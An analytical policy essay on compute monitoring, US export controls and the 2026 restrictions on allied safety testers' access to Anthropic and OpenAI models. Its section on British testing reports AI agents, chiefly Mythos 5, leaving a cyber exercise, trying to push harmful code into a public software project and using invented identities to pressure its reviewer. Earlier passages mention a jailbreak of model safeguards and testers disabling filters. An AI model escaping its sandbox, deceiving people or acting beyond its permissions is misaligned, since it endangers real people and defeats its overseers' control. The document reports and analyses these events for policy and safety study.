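Control of compute could help states enforce an agreement, because large training runs need many chips in places that inspectors can find. Suppose countries agree to report any training run above 10²⁶ operations, and an advanced chip performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. The 4,000 chips in Abu Dhabi's sovereign cloud would need about 290 days for such a run. The 500,000 chips that the UAE may import in a year could in principle do it in just over two days. Inspectors could therefore concentrate on the largest sites.

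The limit would have to fall over time. Egan cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given ability halves every eight months. After two years, a developer could match the original model with an eighth of the operations, which would take the Abu Dhabi cloud about 36 days. Inspectors would then have to watch many more sites, and distillation would shorten the time further.

Richardson and colleagues suggest that data centre operators could keep records, verify what AI companies say about their compute use and enforce rules. American companies run so much of the world's compute that the US government could get a lot of information from them without a treaty. Other governments might reasonably call that surveillance. If each country had its own operators, they could all report to a shared body under the same rules, but a government could order its operators to lie. Inspectors would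 still need to check some sites themselves, including American ones.

Export controls make a system for monitoring AI chips easier to create in some ways and harder in others. The United States can require buyers to report where their chips are and who uses them as a condition of the export licence. But it also uses licences to hold China back, which gives China reason to suspect any monitoring that Washington proposes and to make chips that fall outside it. The more of its own chips China makes, the more an agreement will depend on Chinese records, which the United States cannot demand as a condition of sale.

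## Restrictions on access to frontier models and their effect on safety testing

Safety testers need access to the model itself, so they depend on whoever controls it, unlike inspectors, who can count the chips in a data centre without seeing the models trained there. In June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from two American models, and over the next four months British and European testers repeatedly had to wait for access. The government was making a national claim to the models but also had a safety reason for acting, so it is hard to tell which led to the delays.

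### How pre-release testing works

The UK founded its AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023, and leading developers have let it test their models before release, though no law obliges them to. For example, AISI had an early version of Anthropic's Opus 4.5 act as a research assistant in a simulated AI laboratory and looked for signs of misbehaviour. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has had similar agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI since 2024. It had added agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI by May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

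Official testers such as AISI get access to models before release, and developers let AISI switch off the filters they usually run to block dangerous requests. AISI can then find out what a model could do for someone who got past the filters. An institute that has to wait for the public release must test later and with the filters on. If the developer releases a model only to approved partners, an institute that is not among them cannot test it at all.

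The institutes also work together through a network founded in 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members renamed the network from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

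In a joint exercise led by Britain, Singapore and Japan, members of the network have tested AI agents for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cybersecurity problems (the Australian government's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025)). The network published its first joint guidance on 24 July 2026, less than a month after the US government lifted its June order. The guidance covers how to choose a test, bring out a model's full ability, and record settings and scoring so that institutes can compare results (AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026)).

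American officials took part while openly pursuing national interests. In February 2026, NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, promised to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network (NIST, 2026). The joint guidance builds on NIST's own, so the United States had much to gain from taking part. But the guidance does not require anyone to hand over a model.

### The restrictions of June 2026

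Anthropic's Mythos models are unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The company first offered Mythos in April to a selected group called Project Glasswing, whose members used it to repair their own systems. In AISI's tests, that version was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who could use the models afterwards |
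|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic releases a preview of Mythos | Selected companies and agencies |
| 2 June | An executive order asks developers to show new models to the US government 30 days before wider release | No change, though Anthropic announces wider access to Mythos the same day |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5, a public model of the same class with stronger safeguards | The public can use Fable 5 |
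| 12 June | The Commerce Department orders Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Nobody, because Anthropic switches both off |
| 26 June | The government lets Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for selected organisations | A small group of American companies and agencies |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts the order | Fable 5 returns worldwide on 1 July, but Mythos 5 stays restricted |

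*OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them* reports that the executive order made early access voluntary and ruled out turning it into a licensing system. Chatham House reports that the government first considered a 90-day period and shortened it after lobbying.

The order of 12 June was compulsory and covered foreigners living in the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that this was, by several accounts, the first export control on particular AI models. The order also cut off Americans because, as Stanciuc explains, Anthropic could not practically separate users by nationality on a shared cloud service.

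### The security reason and Anthropic's objection

The Commerce Department's letter did not explain its concern in detail. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company believed officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic said the demonstration it reviewed had found only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. The company argued that if the government recalled every model with such a weakness, developers could hardly release anything.

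Anthropic did not object to the government having the power to stop a release, but wanted that power to rest on a law, a fair and transparent process, and technical evidence. Anthropic sells the models, so it had an interest in playing down the danger, but more than 80 cybersecurity leaders, from firms including Nvidia and Adobe, also asked the government to drop the restrictions. They argued that the ban made it harder to find and repair flaws, and that Anthropic's models were only slightly better than rivals such as the freely available Chinese model Kimi 2.7.

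An administration official told Fox Business that Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to problems with its release had led to the controls (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions* (2026) reported another reason, a suspicion that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos 5.

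These two dangers need different remedies. A jailbreak works for anyone, so the developer needs to repair the safeguard for American users too. If a Chinese group had access to Mythos, the remedy would be stricter checks on the approved partners. Neither danger explains why the government would shut out British testers, who had helped examine Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its launch.

The choice of legal tool may better explain the harm to allied testers. Export controls sort people by nationality, so officials who wanted to act within days may have used them without intending that harm. Using export controls this way was also legally doubtful because, as export lawyers pointed out, foreigners used the models over a remote connection and Anthropic did not physically export them.

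*US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the government lifted the order after Anthropic promised to look for and address security risks, report malicious use to the authorities, and help write standards for later models. These commitments all concern security, but commerce secretary Howard Lutnick said his office had approved Fable 5 partly to "strengthen America's leadership in AI" (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, 2026). He evidently thought that making the model safer was compatible with keeping the country ahead.

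### What foreign governments lost

The EU had negotiated for weeks to get Mythos for its cyber defence. Anthropic offered access in early June, but the American order took it away days later. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 only in September. By then Anthropic had released a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not have.

Britain asked President Trump for an exemption from the June order and was refused, The Next Web reported. The British government already had a £500 million fund for domestic AI developers, and private investors were already planning to put another £1 billion into sovereign infrastructure. The order strengthened the case for these plans, as did the US government's decision to restore American organisations' access to Mythos 5 first.

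Foreign governments still depended on US government approval for access to frontier models after June. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* cites a CNBC report that Anthropic and OpenAI needed the government's explicit approval for their lists of partners. The White House replied that it did not approve releases and that companies took part voluntarily. After the June order, though, a company could reasonably wonder what would happen if it declined.

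Foreign institutes may also have had fewer American test results to read. Catenaa, a small news site, reported that the White House had told CAISI to send its test results to government channels instead of publishing them. If the report is correct, this probably matters as much as the restrictions on access, because an institute that cannot test a model can still learn from another institute's findings if it receives them.

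AISI regained access to Mythos 5 fairly quickly and was testing it again by 25 July, six weeks after the order. Those tests showed what foreign testers can contribute.

### What British testers found

In late July AISI ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models. On 28 July its security team noticed data leaving the test systems unexpectedly, and staff stopped the tests within an hour. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, in 10 of the runs an AI agent had left the exercise and acted against real people or organisations on the internet. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure the reviewer. The reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

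| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| The other five models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

The shares do not estimate how often these models misbehave in ordinary use, because AISI deliberately gave them internet access and turned off the developers' filters. AISI also set up some of the tasks incorrectly, which led the agent to believe it could not succeed within the rules. The runs were not independent either, because one agent left messages and accounts online that later agents found and used. The result does show that Mythos 5 could behave this way over a long period without anyone telling it to deceive people, which AISI had not seen before.

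The finding led to further work in both countries. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the exercise in simulation for AISI. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it targeted were part of the simulation, but its reasons were invalid. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5. They advised testers to treat such behaviour as important evidence of a fault even when the model seems to believe it is in a simulation.

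In September, Anthropic said it planned to analyse AISI's records and that METR, an independent evaluation organisation, would examine other incidents the company had found itself. Anthropic had completed its own analysis of the model's behaviour by 23 October, according to AISI (2026). Anthropic therefore learned about a fault in its model from a foreign government's tests, and other developers could read about the fault.

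American testers might have found the same fault, but a second institute makes finding it more likely. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one run out of 50. An institute that runs it 43 times has about a 58% chance (1 − 0.98⁴³) of seeing the behaviour. If a second institute also runs it 43 times, the chance that at least one of them sees it is about 82%. The gain can be larger if the second institute uses different tests, since some faults appear only under particular conditions.

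However, AISI's mistakes contributed to the incident. It had no system for watching the agents as they worked, and it admits it was too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved. A developer or government could reasonably ask a foreign institute to prove that it can contain a dangerous model before giving it access to the next one. AISI has since tightened its controls.

### Mythos 5.1

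Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September, five weeks after the incident. AISI had not received the model for testing, although comparable American bodies had, according to a Financial Times report described in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Anthropic gave no public explanation.

British officials suspected that American companies were aligning themselves with the Trump administration. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, expected this to continue. He said the US government increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, so a British-led network that depends on early access to American models can look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. According to the Russian newspaper Kommersant, President Trump has similarly said that "globalist" organisations should not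 interfere in the development of American models.

The reported withholding of Mythos 5.1 might also have been Anthropic's own decision about that one model. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* quotes the British government as saying that AISI had tested OpenAI's most powerful model, GPT-6 Astra, before its release a week earlier. If the US government had forbidden all such testing, OpenAI would presumably have withheld its model too.

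A third possible explanation is that the July incident made Anthropic reluctant to send a new cyber model to the place where the previous one had got out of control. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic had paused some outside cybersecurity tests after the incident while it improved containment and monitoring. However, Anthropic had reason to think the new model was less dangerous in this respect, because in its own simulations Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, down from roughly 80% for Mythos 5.

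Evidence for the first reading grew later in the month. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that on 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked to test new American models before AISI did. According to Stan, the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a senior official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

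Anthropic's announcement of Mythos 5.1 fits this account. The company said that only American organisations had the model and that it was working with the US government to extend access to others. Government policy is therefore most likely the main reason for the restriction, though Anthropic's caution after July may have made it more willing to agree. AISI's testing of GPT-6 Astra is compatible with such a policy if American testers had finished with the model before AISI began. In that case, Washington was claiming the right to test first but was not excluding other testers.

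### The October reversal

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had withdrawn its request. Two days earlier, Trump's new AI task force had said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) describes how Britain prepared to use the opportunity to call for international regulation.

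The reversal allowed testing but did not require it. It is unclear whether AISI tested Mythos 5.2, the next model in the series, before its release in November. If it did, Mythos 5.1 looks like an exception. If it did not, the White House request can no longer explain the lack of testing, which was probably due to Anthropic or to some less public arrangement.

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the Mythos 5.1 case a "worrying precedent" and noted that AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, concluded that governments should make independent testing compulsory. Britain could do this for models sold in Britain, but such a law would have had little effect in this case because Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations. A country can demand tests in return for access to its market only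 if the developer wants to sell there and the developer's own government allows the sale.

### Danger, nationality and rivalry as causes

Officials worried about what the models could do and also thought that Americans should have them first. Comparing the decisions helps separate the two motives.

| Decision | What worry about danger explains | What a national claim explains |
|---|---|---|
| The 12 June order | Why it came three days after Fable 5's release, when a jailbreak had just appeared | Why it barred all foreigners, including allied testers |
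| The limits on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in June | Why the government wanted a small group of approved users | Very little, since most Americans had to wait too |
| The return of Mythos 5 on 26 June | Why few organisations received it | Why all of them were American |
| The September request | Why officials wanted to secure systems before sharing the models more widely | Why American systems came first |
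| The October reversal | Little, unless AISI's new security measures reassured officials | Nothing, since the companies were still American |

Worry about danger better explains when the government acted. If officials had simply regarded the models as national property, they could have denied foreigners access to Fable 5 before its release. They also restricted Americans' access when they thought a model was dangerous enough. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that the request over GPT-5.6 was the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch.

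Nationality better explains whom the government left out. The executive order had given American officials priority access ten days before the June ban, so that priority was not a response to the jailbreak. In September the official referred explicitly to the companies' nationality. Neither case proves that the language of national resources caused the exclusion, but in both, a national claim delayed a safety test by an ally.

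Rivalry with China, including the suspected access to Mythos 5, also contributed. Trump told reporters in the summer that he did not want restrictions that would let the United States "come in second to China", according to TechCentral.ie. Fear of China could explain keeping a model's weights secret and checking who uses it, but it hardly explains excluding AISI.

Letting one government test a model first need not do much harm if other governments still have time to test it before release. Suppose that the US government has a new model for 30 days before release and its testers need 10. If it then gives British testers access, they have 20 days to find problems that the Americans missed. If it keeps them out for the full 30 days, they will report their findings only after people have started using the model.

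The June order did not allow an arrangement like this, because it treated AISI's testers the same as any other foreign users. An exemption for allied institutes would have let the US government keep the models from almost all foreigners while more people looked for the faults that worried officials. After July, the government could also have made the exemption depend on how well an institute contained the models it tested.
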